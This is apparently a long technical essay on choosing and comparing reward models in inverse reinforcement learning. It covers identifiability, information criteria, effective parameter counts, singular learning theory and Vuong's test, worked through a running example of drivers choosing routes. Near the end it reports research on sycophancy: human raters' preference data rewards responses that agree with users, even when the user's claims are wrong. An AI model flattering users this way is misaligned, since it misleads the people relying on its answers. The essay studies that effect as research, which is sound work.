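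Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment on an optimal agent can reveal the scale of its reward, or a constant added to the reward of every state. Their agent collects rewards forever, so it receives the constant whatever it does. But a driver's trip ends at the goal, so a constant penalty per road segment makes routes with more segments less attractive. Ziebart and colleagues estimated such a penalty at 1.4 seconds per segment. A constant therefore counts as a parameter only if people can change how often they incur it.

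If no available route has a toll, the toll column is all zeros and its weight has no effect on the likelihood. The same is true if all the routes for a given trip cross the same toll bridge, even if other trips cross no bridge. In both cases, AIC, BIC, WAIC and PSIS-LOO behave as they do with the progress feature. The researcher should remove the toll feature and report that the data contain no information about tolls.

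The problem is different when people could have taken toll roads but never did. Suppose 30 of the lists include one toll route each, and the four routes in each list are otherwise equally attractive. The likelihood keeps rising as the toll weight falls toward minus infinity, where the model in effect deletes the toll routes. The gain in log-likelihood over a toll weight of zero approaches 30 log(4/3), or about 8.6, which is good evidence that these drivers avoid tolls but doesn't show how strongly. AIC and BIC need a maximum of the likelihood, and here there is none, even though the covariance matrix has full rank at every finite weight. WAIC and PSIS-LOO work with a proper prior, but the researcher should repeat them with a wider one, because the prior largely determines how the model treats the next toll route.

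### Near-duplicates

If travel time and distance have a correlation of 0.99 within the route lists, the rank is still two and both weights count toward AIC's penalty. The penalty remains correct in large samples because it depends on how many directions the data can determine, not on how precisely. But the high correlation increases the amount of data needed. The sample size that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require for their error bounds is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Raising the correlation of two standardized features from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that eigenvalue to a tenth, so the bounds need about ten times as many trips.

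BIC penalizes the second feature too heavily because it omits the determinant of the curvature, which is small here. Suppose the two weights have independent normal priors, each as informative as one choice. With 200 choices, adding distance to travel time raises the penalty in the log evidence by about 0.9 units, compared with 2.65 in BIC. Under the same priors, WAIC and PSIS-LOO would give the pair about 1.7 effective parameters. The prior partly determines the balance between the two weights, so a researcher who relies on these scores should check that a different prior gives a similar answer.

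The individual weights are unreliable whichever score is used. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each weight is about seven times what it would be with uncorrelated features. Keeping both features is fine for prediction. If the weights themselves matter, one can report a combination of them that the data determine well, or collect trips on which the short route is slow. Letting the software round such a matrix down to rank one is a mistake, because it removes one parameter from the penalty while the fitted model still uses both weights.

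### Weights that stop at zero

Researchers often require every cost to be non-negative because they assume that nobody likes hills or traffic signals. If the best unconstrained estimate of a cost is negative, the constrained estimate is zero. The quadratic approximations behind AIC and BIC assume that the peak lies inside the allowed range, so they don't apply directly when an estimate is on the boundary at zero.

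AIC's parameter count should leave out a weight that has stopped at zero. Suppose drivers don't care about signals at all. In large samples, the unconstrained estimate of the signal weight falls below zero half the time, and the constrained fit then gains nothing from including the weight. Let z be the unconstrained estimate divided by its standard error. The optimism is z² when z is positive and zero otherwise, which averages ½ instead of the usual 1. Counting the weight only when it ends up above zero gives the same average penalty, since that happens in half of all datasets.

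BIC should still count the weight on signals. The larger model spreads its prior over positive weights, and the data favor none of them over zero. Suppose the unconstrained estimate lies one standard error below zero, and the prior is half of a normal distribution that carries as much information as one choice. With 200 choices, the log evidence favors the model without signals by about 3.3 units, or odds of 27 to 1. If BIC left the weight out of its count, the two models would tie. Counting it gives a difference of 2.65 units, which is closer to 3.3 but still somewhat too small.

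WAIC and PSIS-LOO need no parameter count, provided that the prior allows only non-negative costs. The posterior then concentrates near zero, and the weight adds less than one effective parameter, about 0.36 if the unconstrained estimate is exactly zero and the prior is weak. Every draw is positive, so the posterior mean is positive even for a useless feature. The researcher should therefore compare the score with that of the model without the feature, and also fit the model once without the constraint. An estimate far below zero suggests that the assumed sign is wrong or that a related feature is missing.

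### Equal scores, different rewards

Correct counting makes the scores valid for behavior in the setting that produced the data, but more than one reward can still explain that behavior equally well. In a town where every main road is fast and every fast road is a main road, a reward that uses travel time and kilometers of main road has the same feature table as one that uses travel time and kilometers of fast road. The two candidates therefore have the same likelihood at every setting of the weights, so their AIC and BIC scores are equal. Their WAIC and PSIS-LOO scores are also equal if the priors match. Data from more trips in the same town would not change this.

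Then the town lowers the speed limit on an old main road and opens a fast bypass that is not classified as a main road. Suppose the estimated reward is 0.3 per kilometer in both models, and the routes in each pair take equally long:

| Route | Main road (km) | Fast road (km) | Probability, main-road reward | Probability, fast-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: main road | 6 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
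| Before: back streets | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After: old main road | 6 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| After: new bypass | 0 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If one of the two rewards is correct, each choice between the old road and the bypass favors it over the other by about 1.3 units of log-likelihood on average. Ten such choices would usually be enough to identify the correct reward, which thousands of earlier trips could not do.

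Before the change, a researcher could keep both features and see from the rank that the data determine only the sum of their weights. With independent normal priors of standard deviation 0.3 on each weight, the difference between the weights stays as uncertain as it was before the data. Moving that difference one standard deviation in either direction changes the predicted share for the old main road to 93% or 7%. That range reflects what the data support far better than a confident prediction of 86%.

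In practice, main roads and fast roads would probably differ on a few trips, so the scores would differ slightly. If they differ on only 2 of the 200 lists, the comparison depends almost entirely on those two choices, and the researcher should look at them before concluding anything about what drivers value.

Shaping creates the same kind of tie. Rawat and Rust note that one can always define a reward as r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the log of the observed choice probability. This reward reproduces the behavior perfectly but only records what people did at each junction. If the road network changes, it still favors the old turns, regardless of where they now lead.

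A progress feature can cause similar trouble. If the program recalculates progress from the junction the driver reaches, the feature's weight has no effect on any network where trips end at the goal. But if the program stores a fixed value for each turn, such as 0.8 km for turning left at a certain junction, that value stays the same after a road closure, even though the left turn may now lead away from the goal. The weight, which the original data could not determine, then changes the predictions.

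Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which this kind of difference had a large effect. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A controller trained with an imitation method whose reward depended on the original dynamics failed completely. With a method designed to separate the reward from shaping terms, the robot learned a new way to crawl.

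### What other environments add

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove ambiguity that more data from the first would not remove. For a linear reward, the covariance matrices of the two environments are added, so a combination of weights stays undetermined only if it has no effect in either environment. In the example with the bypass, the combined matrix for travel time, main roads and fast roads has rank three instead of two, so AIC and BIC for the combined data should count all three weights. This assumes that people have the same reward and the same noise in both environments.

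Cao and colleagues similarly prove that, when a reward can vary freely by state and action, two sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors determine it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If shaping the original reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward, both environments are consistent with the original and new rewards.

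In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a rank test. In each environment, the reward equals a known function of the observed policy plus terms that contain the unknown soft values. Setting the expressions for two environments equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. If there are S states, the equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2S − 1. They tried this on a grid of 100 squares, where moves went to a random neighboring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The matrix had the required rank, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

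Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves on its own, as the weather does, a freely varying reward stays undetermined no matter how many environments are observed. Drivers may hate rain, but if no choice of route changes whether it rains, we can't infer this from their routes. A short feature list can remove this problem. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, productivity changed independently of the firm's actions. With 400 states, the matrix used to test whether the reward was determined had rank 552, short of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the corresponding matrix reached its full rank of 803, and they recovered the weights exactly.

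These tests assume known transition probabilities, and small estimation errors can make a matrix that lacks the required rank appear to have it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin for the second-smallest singular value, which should exceed about 0.025 with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01 in each estimated transition matrix.

### Transfer as a test

A researcher who only wants to predict behavior in one new environment doesn't need to determine the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the observed environments gives optimal behavior in the new one if and only if demonstrations from the new one would add no information about the reward. In the investment model, the unrestricted reward remained ambiguous, but it correctly predicted behavior in a third environment with much more variable productivity.

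For linear rewards, the corresponding check needs the new options but no new choices. The researcher computes the rank of the feature table for the old route lists, adds the lists for the new network and computes the rank again. If the rank stays the same, all the tied weights make the same predictions on the new network. If it rises, at least one prediction depends on a combination of weights that the old data could not determine. If two rewards use different features, such as main roads in one and fast roads in the other, the table should include both.

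When the rank rises, the best remedy is to collect choices in situations where the tied rewards favor different options. Amin and Singh prove that a researcher who can choose which environments to observe does nearly as well as possible by picking the most informative one at each stage. A navigation company could do something similar by recording trips in places where main roads are slow.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare ways of acting when no new data are available. Using any reward that fits is optimistic, and planning for the worst one can be too cautious. They favor averaging over the rewards that fit equally well, but warn that the average depends on the prior. Even a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed any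 behavior. They derive priors without this bias and plan with the resulting average reward. For the bypass, averaging would predict a roughly even split, which is sensible for planning but is not evidence about what drivers want.

With demonstrations from several towns, the researcher can test transfer directly by fitting each feature set to all the towns but one and scoring its predictions of the choices in the remaining town without refitting. This is cross-validation with the environment as the left-out unit. Ordinary PSIS-LOO over trips cannot replace this test, because it predicts each trip from others on the same roads. With only three or four towns the result will be noisy, and a feature set can score best because one town happens to suit it. Still, if two feature sets predict trips equally well within each town and one predicts clearly better in the left-out towns, that one has much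 better support as a description of what drivers value.

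## Effective parameters of neural and other flexible rewards

A neural reward passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, whereas a linear reward takes a single weighted sum. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, trained a neural reward on taxi GPS data from Shanghai and let it depend on the trip's destination. It predicted routes better than linear choice models, even to destinations absent from the training data. Zhao and Liang compared the models by their predictions. AIC or BIC with a raw weight count would have been useless for this comparison.

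Suppose a network with one layer of 32 hidden units replaces the linear reward in the running example. Each unit has a weight for every feature, a constant, and an output weight, so Set A has 160 weights and Set B has 256. Because the three extra features add 96 weights, AIC requires Set B to raise the log-likelihood by 96 units, and BIC requires 254. The linear version of Set A already reaches a log-likelihood of −210, and no log-likelihood can exceed zero, so BIC would reject Set B even if Set B predicted every choice with certainty. Doubling the number of hidden units would double both requirements, though it might barely change the predictions.

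Both formulas also assume that the weights maximize the likelihood. People who train networks usually avoid the maximum by penalizing large weights or stopping early, because a network at its maximum fits noise.

### A penalized linear reward

A linear reward with a penalty on large weights already needs a fractional count. Training then maximizes

ℓ(θ) − (α/2)|θ|²

which is the same as assuming a normal prior with variance 1/α for each weight. Near the peak, the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, and one can rotate the weights so that its curvature splits into separate directions. The curvature in each direction, summed over all choices, is an eigenvalue h of the curvature matrix. (Many papers write λ for h, but they also use λ for the learning coefficient, which comes up below.)

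In a direction with curvature h, the penalty shrinks the maximum-likelihood estimate to a fraction h/(h + α) of its value. Working through the same three brackets as for AIC, the optimism in that direction comes to h times the covariance between the shrunken and unshrunken estimates. The unshrunken estimate has variance 1/h, so the optimism is exactly the fraction that survives. The effective number of parameters is therefore

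k_eff = Σ h / (h + α)

Five weights with the following eigenvalues count as about 3.1 parameters when α is 1:

| Eigenvalue h | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

AIC's penalty at α = 1 is then 6.2 instead of 10, and the log-likelihood is evaluated at the penalized weights. Like ordinary AIC, this assumes the softmax model is correct.

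The same argument applies to early stopping. Gradient descent started from zero with step size η recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the estimate after t steps. With a step size of 0.01 and 100 steps, the five weights count as 3.4 effective parameters, even without a penalty.

The α in the formula is easy to confuse with the weight penalty set in software. Most training programs average the loss over observations, but the formula uses the summed log-likelihood, so a weight penalty of 0.01 on 200 choices corresponds to α = 2.

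The effective count does not belong in BIC. For the penalized reward, with θ̃ for the fitted weights, the Laplace approximation to the evidence is

log p(y) ≈ ℓ(θ̃) − (α/2)|θ̃|² − ½ Σ log(1 + h/α)

The last term is 4.8 for the five weights at α = 1. Multiplying ½ log 200 by the effective count would instead give 8.2, and multiplying it by the raw count gives 13.2. If the researcher chooses α to maximize the evidence, α|θ̃|² equals k_eff, so the middle term adds another 1.5. The approximation takes no more work than computing the eigenvalues, so there is no reason to use the effective count in BIC's formula.

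### From features to gradients

For a network, the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights takes the place of the features. Let Jᵢ be the table of these gradients for the routes in choice i, with one row per route, and let Cᵢ be the covariance matrix of the model's choice, with pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₘ elsewhere. The curvature of the negative log-likelihood is

Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Cᵢ Jᵢ − Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) ∇²rᵢⱼ

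where yᵢⱼ is 1 for the chosen route and 0 for the others, and ∇²rᵢⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of that route's reward. The second sum averages zero if the predicted probabilities are right. Dropping it leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative. With a linear reward, Jᵢ is just the feature table and the Gauss-Newton matrix is the summed feature covariance.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applies Σ h/(h + α) to the curvature of deep networks. Among networks with the same parameterization and a low training loss, those with a lower effective count generalized better. This finding supports using the effective count to compare feature sets, but it doesn't exactly cover that case because two feature sets give the first layer different inputs.

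A choice among four routes adds at most three nonzero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton matrix, and a preference between two outputs adds at most one. A reward model with billions of weights, fitted to 15,000 preference pairs, therefore has at most 15,000 effective parameters. One can compute all the nonzero eigenvalues from a smaller matrix with one row and one column per pair. The full Gauss-Newton matrix would have a trillion entries even for a network with a million weights.

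A Laplace approximation uses this matrix to approximate the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the trained weights with covariance (G + αI)⁻¹, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and I the identity matrix. Draws from this distribution can be used to compute the table of log-likelihoods for WAIC and PSIS-LOO. It makes sense to compute the rewards for these draws with the network's linear approximation around the trained weights, because G is the exact curvature of the loss under that approximation and the original network can give erratic rewards at weights that are plausible under the Laplace approximation.

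Last-layer Laplace, a version that takes less computation, holds every layer fixed except the final one and treats the outputs of the hidden units as features. This is reasonable if the hidden layers were trained on other data, as when a developer adds a reward layer to a frozen language model. It is a bad way to compare feature sets if the hidden layers were trained on the same choices. In the network above, Sets A and B both have 32 weights in the last layer, so gradient, main-road share and signals would add almost nothing to the effective count, although the network used 96 more weights to fit them. Three columns of random numbers would also add almost nothing to the count.

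Full Laplace approximations also have problems, because the trained weights may not be at a peak of the posterior, the posterior may have many separate peaks, and the parameter count depends on how the network divides a reward among its layers. For example, suppose the weight on gradient is a product ab, and the data give that product a curvature of 1. With α = 1, the pair counts as 0.67 parameters when a and b are both 1, and as 0.99 when a is 10 and b is 0.1, though the reward is identical. Training to convergence with the same α favors the balanced pair, so the count is only meaningful for the α used in training. The worst case is a = b = 0, where the derivatives of the product with respect to a and b are both zero, so the formula counts no parameters.

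### The learning coefficient

That last case matters because a useless feature produces it. If drivers ignore gradient, the true value of ab is zero, which holds along two crossing lines of weights, a = 0 and b = 0, so the log-likelihood has no single rounded peak to approximate. Such a model is called singular, and Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the curvature with a measurement of volume.

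BIC's penalty reflects how small a share of the prior lies close to the best fit, which here means an expected loss within about 1/n of the minimum. The negative log of that share grows like (k/2) log n in a regular model. In a singular model, it grows like λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. Computing the share for weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the loss equal to the squared error in the reward weight, shows the difference:

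| Model for a useless feature | Penalty at n = 200 | Penalty at n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary weight | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| A product of two weights | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Two separately determined weights | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The product has two weights but a learning coefficient of ½, the same as one ordinary weight. Its penalty is lower than that weight's because the near-optimal region includes long strips along both lines. The multiplicity m captures this effect. It is 2 here, and it reduces the penalty by (m − 1) log log n.

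WAIC depends on another quantity, the singular fluctuation ν. As n grows, the average of WAIC's penalty, p_waic, approaches 2ν. In a regular, correctly specified model, λ and ν both equal k/2, and the familiar penalties return. In a regular but misspecified model, λ remains k/2 while 2ν becomes Takeuchi's trace. For the driver whose frequencies gave a trace of 1.28, λ is therefore 0.5 and ν is 0.64. (Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, prints ν as the whole trace in this case, but the paper's other formulas require half of it.)

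In Watanabe's experiment in that paper, the network had three hidden units and 18 weights, and the data came from a network with only one hidden unit. Over 100 datasets of 200 observations, λ was about 5.6 and ν about 7.9, against 9 for both in a regular model. On the log-likelihood scale, BIC's penalty would be 47.7 and the singular penalty is 29.7. WAIC's penalty changes less, with p_waic averaging 15.8 instead of 18. The network's loss on new data exceeded the minimum by about 5.3 units per 200 observations, close to λ. So in a singular model p_waic measures the gap between fit to the observed data and fit to new data, but it does not equal twice the extra loss from estimating the weights, as it would in a regular model.

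The same paper proves that the excess loss on new data and the excess leave-one-out loss add up to about 2λ/n, so when one is unusually low for a dataset, the other is unusually high. In the experiment, their correlation was −0.85. The result also holds for regular models. An unusually good leave-one-out score therefore doesn't indicate that this particular fit will predict unusually well.

### One model, four counts

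The learning coefficient depends on the truth as well as on the model. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, derive it exactly for a logistic model from educational testing that also fits preference data. Suppose 20 raters judge the same ten pairs of outputs. Each rater has one trait, such as a taste for long answers, and each pair has a sensitivity to that trait and a point at which preferences switch. Fixing one rater's trait at zero leaves 39 weights. The effective count for the evidence, 2λ, is

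| True behavior | 2λ |
|---|---|
| Raters differ on all ten pairs | 38 |
| Raters differ on four pairs | 32 |
| Raters have equal probabilities, but not all are 50% | 29 |
| Every probability is 50% | 10 |

No single value of k could be right in all four rows. The formulas describe what happens as the number of complete 20-by-10 tables of judgments grows, so they don't apply directly to a study that keeps adding raters.

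Exact results like these are rare. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) calls direct computation of λ generally impractical for large models, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the theory also assumes independent, identically distributed data. Dependence within trips and within people is therefore a problem here too.

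### WBIC

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, avoids the need to know λ. WBIC is the average of −ℓ(θ) over a flattened posterior, in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by β = 1/log n. For 200 choices β is 0.19, so the sampler treats the data as if they were about 38 choices. A regular model shows why this works. Flattening raises the variance in a direction with curvature h to 1/(βh), which lowers the average log-likelihood by ½h × 1/(βh) = 1/(2β), or ½ log n. That is BIC's penalty for one parameter. In a singular model, the same average gives λ log n automatically. (WBIC must be doubled before one compares it with BIC as defined earlier.)

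WBIC takes one extra run of the sampler per feature set, at the new temperature. Watanabe tested it on a regression that passes six inputs through a narrow linear layer to six outputs. The true width of the layer was three, and each of 100 datasets had 500 observations. WBIC selected a width of three every time. A fourth unit adds 12 weights, which would raise the BIC penalty by 37 units of log-likelihood, but the average difference in WBIC between widths three and four was only 6.8.

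WBIC approximates the evidence imperfectly. According to *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), its expected value has no log log n term, so it misses the effect of multiplicity. Watanabe also shows that in some singular models it has a random error that grows with the square root of log n. A WBIC difference of one or two units is therefore a weak reason to prefer one feature set over another.

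BIC's heavier penalty is sometimes appropriate. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compares two nearly equivalent causal models at a singular point. BIC favored the one with fewer connections, while WBIC scored them almost equally. Someone who wants the shortest adequate list of features may prefer BIC's choice. Factor analysis is also singular, so BIC does not approximate the evidence there, but *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that BIC still finds the smallest best-fitting model under stated conditions.

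### Estimates near a trained network

Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is not realistic, but one can sample near the trained weights w₀. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) distinguishes the coefficient of such a neighborhood from that of the whole model. With L for the negative log-likelihood per observation, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of L over the local draws − L(w₀)), with β = 1/log n

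An extra term in the prior keeps the draws near w₀. The trained network's negative log-likelihood plus λ̂ log n then approximates that neighborhood's contribution to the evidence.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested this estimate on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which exact values are known. It compared five samplers that combine gradients from small batches of data with random noise. All five could give accurate averages at some step size. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, often diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. On a small language model, it could also return plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that adapts the step size to each weight was more accurate over a wider range, and it failed in an obvious way when the steps were too large.

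Even a good estimate may be too rough for comparing feature sets. If λ is 1,000 and there are 15,000 preference pairs, a 5% error changes the penalty by 480 units, and few features improve the fit by that much. The errors might partly cancel between two similar networks, but the researcher would have to check this by repeating both estimates with different seeds and step sizes.

### Several intentions

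A reward model can be singular even without a neural network. Suppose people hurry on some trips and want a pleasant drive on others, and each intention has its own list of weights. With the three features of Set A, the model has seven parameters, which are three weights for each intention and the share q of trips that follow the second. This model is a mixture, and Watanabe names mixtures and hidden Markov models among the standard singular models. A hidden Markov model would describe a driver who switches intentions during a trip.

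If everyone really has a single intention, the model fits the data equally well with q = 0 and any second list of weights, or with two identical lists and any q. Near q = 0, only the first three weights and q affect the fit, so λ is at most 2, not 3.5. The second intention then adds at most 2.6 units to the penalty in the evidence at n = 200, whereas BIC adds 10.6 for its four parameters. If there are two clearly different intentions, both common, the model is regular apart from label swapping, and BIC's parameter count is right.

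Replacing k with 2λ in BIC would not solve the problem, because the maximized log-likelihood is also more inflated in a singular model. Fitting can select, from every possible second intention, one that suits a few odd trips. Watanabe warns against using the maximized log-likelihood for this reason. WBIC avoids the inflation by averaging over the weights instead of taking the best ones. WAIC and PSIS-LOO avoid it too, and swapped labels do not affect them, since they use only the predicted probabilities.

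### When the draws come from an ensemble

Developers often train several reward networks from different random starting points and treat them as posterior draws. p_waic and p_loo can be computed from these draws, but the results may be unrelated to optimism. For example, a linear reward's penalized log-likelihood has a single peak, so all members of the ensemble reach the same weights. The variance across draws and p_waic are then both zero, although the true optimism may be three or more. In a network, the variance measures how much the fitted reward depends on the starting point.

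Training each member on a resampled dataset is better, because the members then vary roughly as estimates from different datasets would. For a regular, correctly specified model, p_waic is then close to k. Misspecification affects p_waic twice, however, so the driver with a trace of 1.28 would get a p_waic of 1.28² ≈ 1.64.

Ensembles cause more problems for PSIS-LOO than for WAIC. The harmonic mean in PSIS-LOO works only with draws from the posterior. Reweighting can correct draws from a Laplace approximation, but it requires a known density, which an ensemble lacks. Five or ten members are also too few to estimate k-hat, so the usual check for unreliable estimates is unavailable where it would be most useful.

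Errors from approximate samplers are harder to notice. If a sampler's draws have twice the variance of the posterior, p_waic roughly doubles. If the sampler stays near one solution and misses others, p_waic will usually be too low. Watanabe cautions that WAIC and the two ways of computing leave-one-out can all disagree when the posterior is poorly approximated. Even with good draws, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation* advises against overinterpreting p_waic as a measure of complexity, since its purpose is to estimate optimism.

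For an ensemble, K-fold cross-validation is the safest choice. The researcher retrains all the members for each fold and scores the average of their predicted probabilities. The score reflects the whole training procedure, including early stopping and the choice of seeds, and doesn't assume that the members are draws from a posterior distribution.

### Does the evidence predict generalization?

The disagreement between Gronau and Wagenmakers and Vehtari and colleagues about prediction and evidence becomes sharper with flexible rewards, because the prior on a network's weights rarely expresses anyone's beliefs. The chain rule shows what is at stake:

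log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every term is a prediction made before the model uses the outcome. This is the best argument for using the evidence to judge generalization, and the evidence needs no held-out data. But the early terms score a model fitted to almost no data, and a researcher who will use the reward after 200 choices may not care how well it predicted the third.

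For the five eigenvalues, making the prior ten times wider, from α = 1 to α = 0.01, raises the determinant term in the evidence from 4.8 to 13.7 units, but raises the effective count only from 3.1 to 4.5. A feature set could therefore lose on evidence simply because its units of measurement made the default prior too wide.

In large samples, the two goals are closer than this suggests. Among models whose best fits are equally good, the total penalty in the evidence is λ log n, and the expected excess loss on the next observation is λ/n, the rate at which that penalty grows with n. Both criteria therefore favor the model with the smaller λ. They disagree when a larger model has a slightly better best fit but the sample is still too small for that advantage to offset its larger early prediction losses. Watanabe treats them as different criteria, each important for its own purpose.

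One compromise is to condition on the first part of the data and score only the rest. With a prior worth one choice, the penalty for each well-determined weight is 2.65 units over 200 choices, but only 0.34 after conditioning on the first 100. In the linear running example, the full evidence favored Set A by about 1.5 units. If the extra features help equally in both halves, the evidence from the second half alone would favor Set B by about the same amount. The result depends on which choices come first, so averaging over several orders is better. The ordinary evidence is often sensible for choosing α within one architecture, but held-out prediction is easier to defend for comparing feature sets that feed different networks.

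### Twenty-three features and 52 billion weights

Preference data offer a real, though now historical, comparison between a short feature list and a large network. To learn what human raters reward, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features (24 according to their appendix), such as which response was more truthful or agreed better with the user. Each feature took the value −1, 0 or 1. A Bayesian logistic regression on these values predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences. For comparison, they quoted about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model that Bai and colleagues had trained on the same data in 2022.

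The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally good. The first is based on 1,000 pairs, so its standard error is 1.4 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also tuned the width of the prior for held-out accuracy, apparently on the same pairs, which would make the figure slightly optimistic. The count of 23 also leaves out the very large network that had to read both responses to produce the features.

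Accuracy also misses differences that elpd would show. Suppose two well-calibrated models are both right 71.3% of the time, but one gives its preferred response a probability of 0.713 in every pair, while the other gives 0.926 in half of the pairs and 0.5 in the rest. Over 1,000 pairs, the second model's log score is about 121 units higher. Sharma and colleagues could have compared feature sets better, since their 6,000 posterior draws and 15,000 pairs are enough to compute the log-likelihood table used for WAIC and PSIS-LOO. They reported accuracy and effect sizes, which suited their question. A single feature changed the probability of preference by up to about 6 percentage points, and agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first.

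More recent work suggests that one weight for agreement is too simple. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets validated the user's claims. Without fitting a reward model, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries.

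The pattern also depended on whether the user was right. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, it was 14.2 and 4.1. These are raw differences that do not hold other features fixed, but they suggest candidates to compare. The validity of the user's claim is a property of the prompt, so on its own it cancels when a linear reward compares two responses to the same prompt. Its product with agreement does not cancel, and including that product adds one parameter to a linear model. A neural reward could learn the same interaction without anyone specifying it, and only an effective parameter count or a held-out score can show the effect of that added complexity. If the three datasets are pooled, a shared weight on agreement would misdescribe at least one group of raters,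 while separate weights would add two parameters for each feature that gets them.

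## Comparing feature sets when neither contains the other

Set A describes each route by travel time, distance and turns. Suppose Set C uses travel time, gradient and traffic signals, and has a log-likelihood of −206.0 on the same 200 choices, against −210.0 for Set A. Both sets have three weights, so the penalties cancel, and C's AIC and BIC are both 8.0 lower than A's. By common rules of thumb, a difference of 8 is strong evidence for C. But those rules don't account for how much the difference would vary from one sample of 200 choices to the next, and for non-nested sets it can vary a lot.

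### Why the chi-squared distribution does not apply

The usual test for nested sets compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra feature. This test doesn't apply to Sets A and C, because neither contains the other. C has no more features than A, which would leave zero degrees of freedom, and counting only the two features that C has and A lacks would give an invalid p-value of 0.018.

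To see why, let dᵢ be the log probability of choice i under Set C minus its log probability under Set A, with each set at the weights it would reach given unlimited data. The observed difference between the maximized log-likelihoods is then

ℓ_C − ℓ_A = Σ dᵢ + (C's gain from fitting) − (A's gain from fitting)

If Set A is nested in a larger set and the extra features are useless, the larger set's best weights on them are zero. Both sets then give the same probabilities, so every dᵢ is zero and only the gains from fitting remain. Twice the difference between these gains has a chi-squared distribution and does not grow with the sample size.

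For A and C the dᵢ are generally not zero, even if the two sets are equally good on average, because each set predicts some trips better than the other does. If the dᵢ are independent with standard deviation ω, their sum has standard deviation ω√n, while the gains from fitting stay at about 1.5 units each. With ω = 0.35, the standard deviation of the sum is 4.9 units at 200 choices and 49 at 20,000. A real advantage grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds this noise, but the noise keeps growing and never converges to a fixed distribution like the chi-squared.

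### Vuong's test

Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, built a test on this result. The null hypothesis is that both models are equally close to the true process, which here means that the average dᵢ is zero. Neither model has to be true. The steps for Sets A and C are:

1. Fit both sets to the same choices and record the log-likelihood of each choice under each set.
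2. Subtract A's value from C's for every choice. Suppose the differences have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation ω̂ of 0.35.
3. Check that the data can tell the two models apart, by testing whether the true ω is zero. The statistic is nω̂², here 24.5.
4. If they can, divide the total difference by its standard error, ω̂√n. This gives z = 4.0/4.9, or about 0.8. A value above 1.96 would favor C at the usual 5% level, and one below −1.96 would favor A.

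A z of 0.8 gives a p-value of 0.42, so these data are not enough to tell which set is closer to the truth. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, C's lead would reach two standard errors at about 1,225 choices. *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) compares the last step to a paired-samples t-test in which each observation's two log-likelihoods form a pair.

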